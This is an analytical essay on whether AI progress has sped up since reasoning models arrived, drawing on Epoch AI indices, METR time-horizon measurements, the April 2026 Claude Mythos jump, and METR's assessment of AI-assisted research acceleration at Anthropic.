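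A stricter quality filter leaves less text, so developers have to repeat it more in training. This is often worthwhile. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which the best results came from keeping about a tenth of a web crawl, and repeating that tenth apparently worked at least as well as using the rest. But Chai and Xiong's results suggest that developers can't repeat code as often as prose, which matters if good code is scarce.

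Repeating or rewriting existing text does little to widen the range of things it covers. A model could rewrite a scientific paper a hundred times without recovering the failed experiments behind it. It makes sense to pay people to fill these gaps, because a few hundred experts can record how they do a job that the web barely describes, even though hiring writers is not a realistic way to double the amount of text on the web. According to Forethought, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples.

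The premise that progress depended on abundant, good human data therefore combines two needs, quantity and coverage. Early models needed a lot of ordinary text, and the experiments above suggest that developers can stretch it severalfold. A shortage of text covering the skills models still lack seems more likely to limit progress, and this can happen even while trillions of tokens remain unused.

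### A wall, a tax or a change of slope?

Suppose the supply of text stopped growing today, while the computing power for pretraining kept quadrupling every year, the rate Kim and colleagues cite. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, about half of a well-balanced model's removable loss comes from its limited size and half from limited data. Normally, developers would use each fourfold increase in computing power to double both the number of parameters and the amount of text. With the text fixed, they could only make the model four times as large. The table shows the removable loss in both cases, starting from 100.

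| Year | Text doubles every year | Text stays fixed | Fall during the year with fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 78 | 81 | 19% |
| 2 | 61 | 69 | 15% |
| 3 | 48 | 62 | 11% |
| 4 | 37 | 57 | 7% |
| 5 | 29 | 54 | 5% |

The shortage has little effect in the first year. By the fifth, the removable loss is falling by 5% a year instead of 22%, and it can never go below 50. Progress would therefore slow gradually as developers approached that limit. The slowdown would probably come sooner than the table suggests, because Xu and colleagues found that a lack of text hurts large models more than small ones, an effect the Chinchilla formula leaves out.

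Better methods can postpone the slowdown, but each is a one-off gain. If demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year, four passes over the same text delay the shortage by about a year and a half, a delay already included in Epoch AI's estimate of 2028. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble would add another year and a half, and hiding tokens would add about four months. That would put off the shortage until about 2030, if the gains can be added together and hold at a much larger scale. The largest known training sets have more than ten thousand times as much text as these two experiments used.

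These methods also all require extra computing power to make up for the missing text. To keep the old pace in the table, developers would have to halve, every year, the text needed for a given result. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 a year, but nobody knows how much of that reduction comes from needing less text.

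For pretraining alone, finite data is best described as slowing progress. The claim that good data is running out is roughly right about the quantity of web text, but the effects would build up over several years. Such a gradual shortage gives little reason to expect progress to stop soon after a jump.

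## What happened to progress after reasoning models appeared?

A shortage of text slows pretraining, but developers can also improve a model after pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. The main change in their training was reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Over the next two years, AI progress sped up on most measures that researchers track.

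### How the training works

A developer starts with a pretrained model and a large collection of problems whose answers software can check. A mathematics problem might have a known numerical answer, and a programming problem might come with tests that a correct program passes. One round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several separate attempts at the same problem. They differ because the software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities.
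2. A program checks each final answer and gives the attempt a reward, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become slightly more likely and those in below-average attempts slightly less likely.

In one common version, the size of the adjustment depends on this difference:

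advantage = reward − average reward for the problem

Suppose the model gets 2 of 16 attempts right, for an average of 0.125. Each right attempt has an advantage of +0.875 and each wrong one −0.125, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 attempts are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems can't be too easy or too hard. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At 1% the chance is 15%, and at 0.1% it is under 2%. Good pretraining therefore still matters, because a weak model almost never produces a right answer to reinforce.

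A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic per token, so it can do little computation if it answers at once. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it can use each step in the next one, and the total computation grows with the length of the reasoning. The reward in training depends only on the final answer, so nobody has to show the model how to reach it. Training reinforces whatever reasoning tends to precede right answers, which can include trying a simpler case, checking a result by another route or dropping an approach that has failed. Where longer reasoning succeeds more often, the model learns to write more.

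Correcting mistakes is especially valuable in long tasks. In the 50-step job described earlier, a model with 95% accuracy per step had an 8% chance of finishing. If it corrects half its errors, its effective accuracy per step is 97.5%, and its chance of finishing rises to 28%. If it corrects four errors in five, the chance is 61%.

The method needs problems and ways to check the answers much more than new human text, because the model writes its own training material. A thousand problems, each attempted 16 times at 5,000 tokens per attempt, produce 80 million tokens in one round, and the next round produces different ones. But each attempt gets only one right-or-wrong mark, so the method uses a lot of computing power for each thing the model learns.

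### A step and a faster trend

Comparing models with the same pretraining is the best way to see what the method added. DeepSeek released an ordinary model, V3, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same pretrained base, less than a month later. Epoch AI gives V3 an ECI of 133.1 and R1 139.7, and the uncertainty ranges don't overlap. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its largest Qwen3 model on the same day. The version that reasons at length scored 144.8 and the other 139.0. The first reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only one point more than the original, though both scores are very uncertain.

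A gain of about six points could be a single jump, followed by progress at the old pace. Epoch AI tested this in April 2026 with four metrics: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted their eight candidate curves to the earliest models, then added one model at a time and tested the predictions again. They judged the curves mainly by their average error in predicting the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can appear to progress faster.

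On the first three metrics, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend smoothly upwards did almost as well, so the data don't show whether progress changed pace once or has been accelerating all along. This matters for forecasts because a single change of pace gives no reason to expect another, while a curve that keeps bending upwards implies ever faster progress.

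In a later analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that non-reasoning models improved by 6 ECI points a year and reasoning models by 14. On the day o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6. This step of nearly 5 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above where the old line would have been. Most of that gap, around 13 points, came from the faster trend, and the other 5 or so came from the step.

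The date of the change is less certain than it looks from the two lines. The best non-reasoning models hardly improved between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5). Over the following year they gained 11 points, not far below the reasoning rate. Some of the acceleration may therefore have begun before reasoning models came out, although GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points and the rate depends on the endpoints chosen. Epoch AI also warns that several things changed within a few months: developers did more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and companies used more computing power on each answer.

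WeirdML was the exception and showed no sign of acceleration, as a single straight line fitted its whole history best. Models tested on it get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. The index also covers only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. Progress was not slow, however. The forum post *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the scores into human working time, using a language model's estimates of how long each task would take a person. It finds that this time doubled about every five months from June 2023 to February 2026, along a single curve.

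### METR's shrinking doubling time

In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It revised its tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on a harder set. The last column of this table converts each doubling time to growth over a year.

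| Estimate | Doubling time in months | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023, old tasks | 5.4 | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023, new tasks | 4.3 | 7-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024, old tasks | 3.6 | 10-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024, new tasks | 2.9 | 17-fold |
| November 2026, harder tasks | 3.6 | 10-fold |

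The choice of tasks accounts for part of the apparent speed-up. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend line between them steeper. But progress looks faster in the later period on both the old tasks and the new ones, so the change of tasks can't explain all of the speed-up.

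The scale itself could also create a speed-up, because models can pass quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range, where Nguyen and Fithian found almost no rise in difficulty. METR puts GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an hour in February 2025, so the best models crossed that range during the period when progress seemed to accelerate. This can't explain the growth since then, which has all been above 30 minutes.

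By early 2026 METR was running out of difficult tasks. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of its original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longer tasks. Using November's harder tasks, Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. They also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

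Results were weaker on tasks that called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the doubling time of 3.6 months applies to checkable tasks.

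### The slowdown that forecasters expected

In late 2024, reports of a "data wall" led many people to expect slower progress. GPT-4.5, the model at the centre of those reports, came out in February 2025 with an ECI of 137.6. That was two points above Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, so it was not a disappointment for a model of that kind. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier, presumably with a much smaller pretraining run.

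Some people made the opposite mistake and expected a second jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year. He had thought models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August if developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. METR initially put GPT-5, released that month, at a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that horizons were growing around 50% faster than they had historically, but without a very large jump, even though developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning.

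The first section mentioned a forecast from early 2026 that progress would slow once reinforcement learning took a sizable share of computing spending. As an invented example, suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of the computing power used for training, and a developer multiplies that amount by 40 each year while the total budget grows fourfold. Its share reaches 10% after one year and 100% after two, and from then on it can grow only as fast as the budget. The forecaster expected the doubling time of models' horizons to return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. Models would keep what they had gained, and two years of doubling every three and a half months would leave their horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied, so the fast period would amount to a step spread over two years.

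So far the slowdown has not appeared. The record ECI rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. No model beat that record in July or August, and the best two released in July were about two points below the trend line, though still within the range Epoch AI expected. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, matching the trend line for late September. METR's latest doubling time is about half the old one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that progress at Anthropic may have sped up again, to about twice its historical rate by METR's estimate.

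One comparison does give a slower pace. METR estimated a time horizon of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Reaching 27 hours a year later takes 2.3 doublings, or one about every five months. But the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the range for Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to over 12. The prediction also allows until 2027, and developers rarely publish how they divide computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The prediction's timing looks too early, but its reasoning could still be right.

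Noisy measurements made forecasters change their minds quickly. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% range 5.3 to 66 hours), and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. In November METR found a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her original guess, although the tasks had become harder in the meantime.

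Over a longer period, forecasters usually expected too little progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

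Todd's own forecasts were much too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven famous mathematics problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

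Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last or fall back, so he often forecast a point halfway between the two. That was a sensible hedge, but the faster trend lasted. His list is also biased, because it consists largely of benchmarks and company revenue, where change has been quickest. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by then.

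### Tests and real work

Epoch AI cautions that its three accelerating metrics mostly measure programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately trained models in both, and both suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers. Progress may have sped up less in other areas. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two with the highest ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. This is good evidence that a high ECI doesn't make a model a good employee, but a single test can't show how fast models are approaching that standard.

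*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges benchmark horizons more directly, by comparing them with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside the two companies. At 80% success, horizons estimated from the ECI scores of the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models as of September 2026, the estimate is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

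The larger ratios seem exaggerated. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation from ECI, not a METR measurement. It almost equals the 27 hours that METR later measured at 50% success, though an 80% horizon should be several times shorter. Todd reports that the measured 80% horizon reached 3 hours in April 2026 and was on course for about 6 by the end of the year. Six hours is 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is still a very large gap.

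Much of the remaining gap could come from differences in who was timed. If OpenAI timed its own experienced staff, and outside contractors would take 5 to 18 times as long, as they did compared with METR's own maintainers, a 12-minute task might take a contractor between 1 and 3.6 hours. That would shrink the gap to between twofold and sixfold. Some internal tasks may also be impossible for anyone, which would shorten even a perfect model's horizon.

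The harder of Naam's findings to answer is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A constant gap between benchmarks and real work wouldn't change the rate of progress, but a widening gap would mean that some of the speedup appears only on tests. Four months of data from one company can't establish that the gap is widening, but more evidence of this kind could eventually overturn the case for a general acceleration.

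A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler showed that METR's doubling time is robust to errors in the human timings, although counting the attempts in which people failed made the horizons themselves 28% to 47% longer. He could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports.

### A new method when text was scarce

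Premise 4 of the argument about data is that a further jump needs either superhuman data or a new method of learning. Reasoning models fit that premise well. DeepSeek's R1 improved on V3 through a different kind of training on top of the same pretraining, which required little additional human text.

The same episode shows that we can infer little about timing from the premise. OpenAI released o1-preview two months before the press reported a shortage of data. Someone who accepted all four premises in November 2024 and concluded that progress would be slow for years would have been wrong, because customers were already using the new method. There is also no sign that scarcity of data caused the method to arrive when it was needed, and we can't infer from one well-timed arrival how long the next will take.

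Researchers still disagree about whether such training creates new abilities or mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already sometimes do. Either way, the supply of useful training problems is finite, because a model learns nothing more from a problem once it solves it every time. Developers therefore need a continuing supply of harder problems with reliable checks. They can find or generate these fairly easily in mathematics and programming, but it is much less obvious how software could check whether an AI evaluation is useful or a philosophical argument is sound.

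## Was the Claude Mythos jump of April 2026 followed by another?

Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026, with its earlier models. A straight line through eight of them, ending with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, rises by 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, equivalent to about five months of progress at the earlier rate.

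Anthropic also fitted a second line to its newest models and compared the two slopes. If the second line starts at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it starts at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

The two ratios differ because a slope is a rise divided by a length of time, and both second lines owe their extra rise mostly to Mythos Preview. Suppose that all the earlier models lie exactly on the 13.6-point line, so that the only surprise is the 5.8-point jump:

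| Second line starts at | Time until Mythos Preview | Pace afterwards | Ratio to the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2 months | 48 points a year | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.5 months | 29 points a year | 2.1 |
| A model one year older | 12 months | 19 points a year | 1.4 |

The middle row is close to Anthropic's 28.8. The top row is well below Anthropic's figure of 67.4, which would require a rise of 11 points in two months. Readers of Anthropic's graph saw a rise of about 8 points, from 153 to 161, so the company may have dated the models differently. Over two months, a one-point error in either score changes the slope by 6 points a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* took its title from the higher ratio, since two months at 4.28 times the old pace equal 8.6 months at the old pace.

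Mythos Preview was barely a jump on Epoch AI's public index. Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to that scale and put the model at about 161, when Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was at about 159. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from that spring, adds that 161 was probably slightly too high. The conversion relied on Anthropic's own data, so it wasn't an independent measurement, but it did compare the model with the whole field. Anthropic had been behind the field, so Mythos Preview was a surprise mainly to people who followed only Anthropic.

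### Seven months ahead in hacking

The independent evidence for a jump is strongest in cybersecurity. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and fitted a trend line to the models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

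Some people had found Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 about equal, often because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version in April. Many of the first benchmarks were also too easy to separate the two models, and the gap became clear only when researchers released harder ones.

Most of these benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, heavily checked networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor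 flaw and raised four false alarms.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, and Epoch AI judged it only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. On one test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for the smaller Claude Opus 4.8. The next Mythos model therefore did not bring a second jump in hacking, the skill where the first jump was clearest. The two Mythos models may have come from the same pretraining run, which a commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* inferred from a graph of Anthropic's pretraining loss.

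### The explanations offered that spring

People proposed five explanations for the jump, and each implied something different about the next models.

| Explanation | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Chance | The next models fall back to the old line |
| Catching up with rivals | Anthropic gains quickly until it is level, then moves at the field's pace |
| An unusually large training run | Gains slow down until computing power is back on its own trend |
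| General agentic skill | Fast progress continues, mainly on long tasks that a model carries out by itself |
| Feedback | Fast progress continues and becomes faster still |

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found the first three the most plausible. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company can't make its model five times larger every two months. However, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* noted that the estimated computing power was roughly in line with the industry's long-term trend, although it could still have been high for Anthropic.

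In the fourth explanation, planning and correcting one's own mistakes are general skills, so a model that has learned them well enough for a job of several weeks might manage one of several months with little further training. The essay suggested checking whether Mythos Preview would reach six hours at 80% success on METR's tasks, up from about one hour for Opus 4.6. By Todd's later account, the record that April was three hours, which is half of what the forecast required but still a fast rise for two months.

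The explanation that worried people most was feedback, and the evidence for it was an informal poll on Anthropic's internal chat. About 130 employees answered, and on average they thought Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, explained that Anthropic would then have to value its AI tools as much as having its staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times the normal speed. Redwood Research thought that very unlikely. METR criticised another Anthropic survey that May for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

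Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the true productivity gain at about 1.6 times. Because research also needs computing power, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that this would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. At Anthropic's old pace, that speedup would add 2.7 points over a year, less than half of what Mythos Preview added at once. Anthropic attributed the model's gains to human research but gave no details. Feedback therefore looks like a poor explanation of the April jump, whatever it contributed later.

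### Claude Opus 4.7 lands on the old line

The next result seemed to confirm that the jump was a one-off. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and it scored about 1.0 point above the old trend line, well within the usual scatter.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Opus 4.7 was smaller than Mythos Preview and scored below it, so it could not show how fast Anthropic's best models were improving. For the same reason, it had no effect on the slope ratios. There was also too little time for Mythos Preview to have helped much in building Opus 4.7, even if Anthropic's staff had been using the larger model for some weeks. Opus 4.7 would therefore have scored the same even if such feedback had been about to start.

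The result counts against the possibility that Anthropic had found a new method in early 2026 that immediately improved models of every size. If Opus 4.7 was about as large as Opus 4.6, models of that size were still improving at the old rate, and Mythos Preview's extra points came at least partly from its size. This inference is uncertain because Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos Preview's output, without which Opus 4.7 might have fallen below the trend line.

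Later Opus models did depart from the earlier trend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay replotted the published scores and found that the newer Opus models gained 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos models. The two trend lines would soon cross if this continued, so dprkay interprets the faster gains as the smaller models catching up, perhaps by learning from the larger ones.

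### METR looks inside Anthropic

By autumn there were enough new models to test the spring's explanations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had the best evidence because it included unreleased Anthropic models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

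Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Outsiders can therefore check the trend in benchmark scores, but much less of the reasoning about its causes.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from AECI scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

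METR's ratio of 1.9 is almost the same as the lower of Anthropic's two ratios from April. A forecast that drew the second line from Opus 4.5 would have been about right for the following seven months, but drawing it from Opus 4.6 would have made the forecast badly wrong. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* described a scenario, which it called unlikely, in which time horizons doubled every month and AI could do five-year tasks by the end of 2026. METR's November record for public models was a time horizon of 27 hours.

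When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor standard for judging its progress. Either way, the 1.4 ratio deserves considerable weight in an assessment of AI as a whole.

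Anthropic's estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research had been rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in one of the company's September documents and about 1.7 in another, before METR's estimate of 1.9. In a public document in August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR also read the private version of that document and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

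### Computing power and the part played by AI

The large training run had been one of the favourite explanations in April. METR had Anthropic's internal figures for the compute used in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic had been increasing its compute for years, and the old pace of progress already reflected that growth. To explain a doubling of the pace, compute would have had to grow faster than before, and METR concluded that it had not.

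This makes it hard to attribute a whole year of fast progress to one oversized run, but size may still have mattered in April. Anthropic could have kept its total computing power on its usual trend while putting an unusually large share of it into one model. dprkay similarly suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on the company's compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 fell below it.

METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the old pace was about 15 points a year and the new one is 28.5, AI would be adding about 11 of the extra 13.5 points. Lifland and colleagues estimate from this that AI alone has sped up progress about 1.7 times. METR also thought other causes had probably helped the pace pick up in late 2025.

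Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts METR's conclusion but notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring as a major cause. Another, an insider with access to the facts, gave a "favored interpretation" other than AI, which Anthropic replaced with the words "redacted non-AI factor".

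The pace has stayed at roughly 29 points a year since it first picked up. If non-AI causes started the acceleration and AI now supplies 80% of it, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That could happen if, for instance, a one-off gain from new training methods was running out, but it would be a convenient coincidence, and the public evidence doesn't show it.

### A step, a steeper line or both?

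METR treated the year from October 2025 as one steeper line, and Mythos Preview is not a jump on that line. Others still see a jump. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at the public models could argue for a single step at Mythos, with no change of pace before or after it. He says that including the internal models rules this out.

dprkay agrees that a jump alone no longer fits, but thinks that a jump together with a change of slope fits well. His version has a substantial step at Mythos Preview and a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A rough sum gives a similar answer. Over a year, Anthropic gained about 13.5 points more than the old pace would have given it. If 5.8 of those came from a step in April, the rest of the progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace.

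He wants a step because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7, which came out at almost the same time. His own fit also has a timing problem. If using Mythos Preview inside the company sped up progress, the change should come some time after the model arrived, because training takes months and researchers need time to learn a new tool. When he delayed the change of slope by ten weeks, the later slope came out at 1.69 times the old one, so the data hardly distinguish the two versions. He suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently, which would also remove most of the coincidence in METR's account. He adds that the whole pattern might be noise that happens to match what people already expected.

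### The reasoning-model speed-up, a year late?

The blogger nostalgebraist accepts the doubling but doubts that AI assistance caused it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he starts from the earlier speed-up that came with reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024 and estimates that the best ECI score then began to rise 90% faster. When nostalgebraist looked at each company separately, he found that the speed-up had happened at OpenAI, which then took the lead and set the pace for the whole field. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025.

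Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and progress was roughly linear before and after. If AI assistance had added a second doubling, the frontier should now be moving at four times its original pace, but it isn't. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may simply have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which arrived there later than at OpenAI.

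The public index supports him. The record ECI rose by 14 or 15 points a year from the arrival of reasoning models until September 2026, and it did not speed up again when Anthropic did. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers also supports him, since OpenAI's fast progress raises the pace of the earlier period. His account is consistent with METR's finding on computing power too, because a company can move computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster.

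However, the same break could have different causes in different companies, and METR's staff saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not. The two accounts also predict nearly the same thing in the short run. A late change of method should put Anthropic on a steeper straight line, while feedback should make the line curve upwards. According to a comment on Seth Lifland's thread, Anthropic's best internal model gained 4.5 points between September and November, or about 27 a year, which is no faster than the average since October 2025. But even if the pace were doubling every year, the gain over two months would be less than half a point larger than on a straight line, a difference far too small to detect.

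Evidence from OpenAI is mixed. METR found a recent acceleration in the company's pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes does not depend on reinforcement learning. A late start to reinforcement learning therefore can't explain that acceleration. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user offers a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and computing power in quick succession. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many AI tokens in November as in July, but that the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled out. If AI assistance were doubling the pace of research at Anthropic, one would expect clearer signs of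 the same effect at OpenAI, whose models are nearly as good.

### Google's above-trend model

Google DeepMind also had an above-trend model, Gemini 4 Argon, in October 2026. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that the company credited the score to more computing power and its own increased investment, much as people had explained Mythos Preview in April. Its internal capability index had otherwise risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress.

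This shows that a leading developer can produce a surprising model with negligible feedback, so the surprise alone was not good evidence of feedback at Anthropic. It is less useful for explaining what happened at Anthropic afterwards, where METR measured a year of fast progress and found no matching change in the growth of training compute. Google's position may also have changed. On 29 November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

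### What the later scores rule out

The four patterns implied different scores for Anthropic's best model in November. The old trend line, rising 13.6 points a year, would have reached about 163 by then. If the April jump was a pull-forward, the best model should have been back on that line. If it was a step, the model should have been 5.8 points above the line, at about 169. If the pace doubled after April, the model should have been near 177.

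The model was Claude Fable 5.2, and *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) gives its AECI score as 179.4. A commenter on the same thread found a score of 177.1 for the closely related Mythos 5.2 in another Anthropic document. The two-point difference suggests that scores from different documents aren't strictly comparable, and the April score of 161 was read from a graph. But the error would have to be about eight points for the scores to fit the step, and about fourteen for them to fit the pull-forward.

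For the same reason, neither chance nor a single large training run can explain the whole episode. Anthropic could have repeated such a run, but METR's finding on computing power makes that unlikely. Catching up with rivals, feedback, and a late gain from reinforcement learning are all still possible explanations. It remains unclear whether Mythos Preview was a step on top of a faster trend or just the first conspicuous point on it, because the public scores fit both.

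If Anthropic was improving faster because it was catching up, its pace should fall to the field's now that it is level with its rivals. The first result goes against this. The same commenter reports that Epoch AI scores Fable 5.2 at 173 on the public index, about 5.5 points above the early November trend line of about 167.5. That jump for the whole field is almost exactly the size of the one Mythos Preview made on Anthropic's private index, but it also rests on one model, as the April jump did. On 4 December, Lifland noted that Anthropic already had an internal model at 186.3 AECI, another 7 points up.

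## Can a model surpass the human data it learned from?

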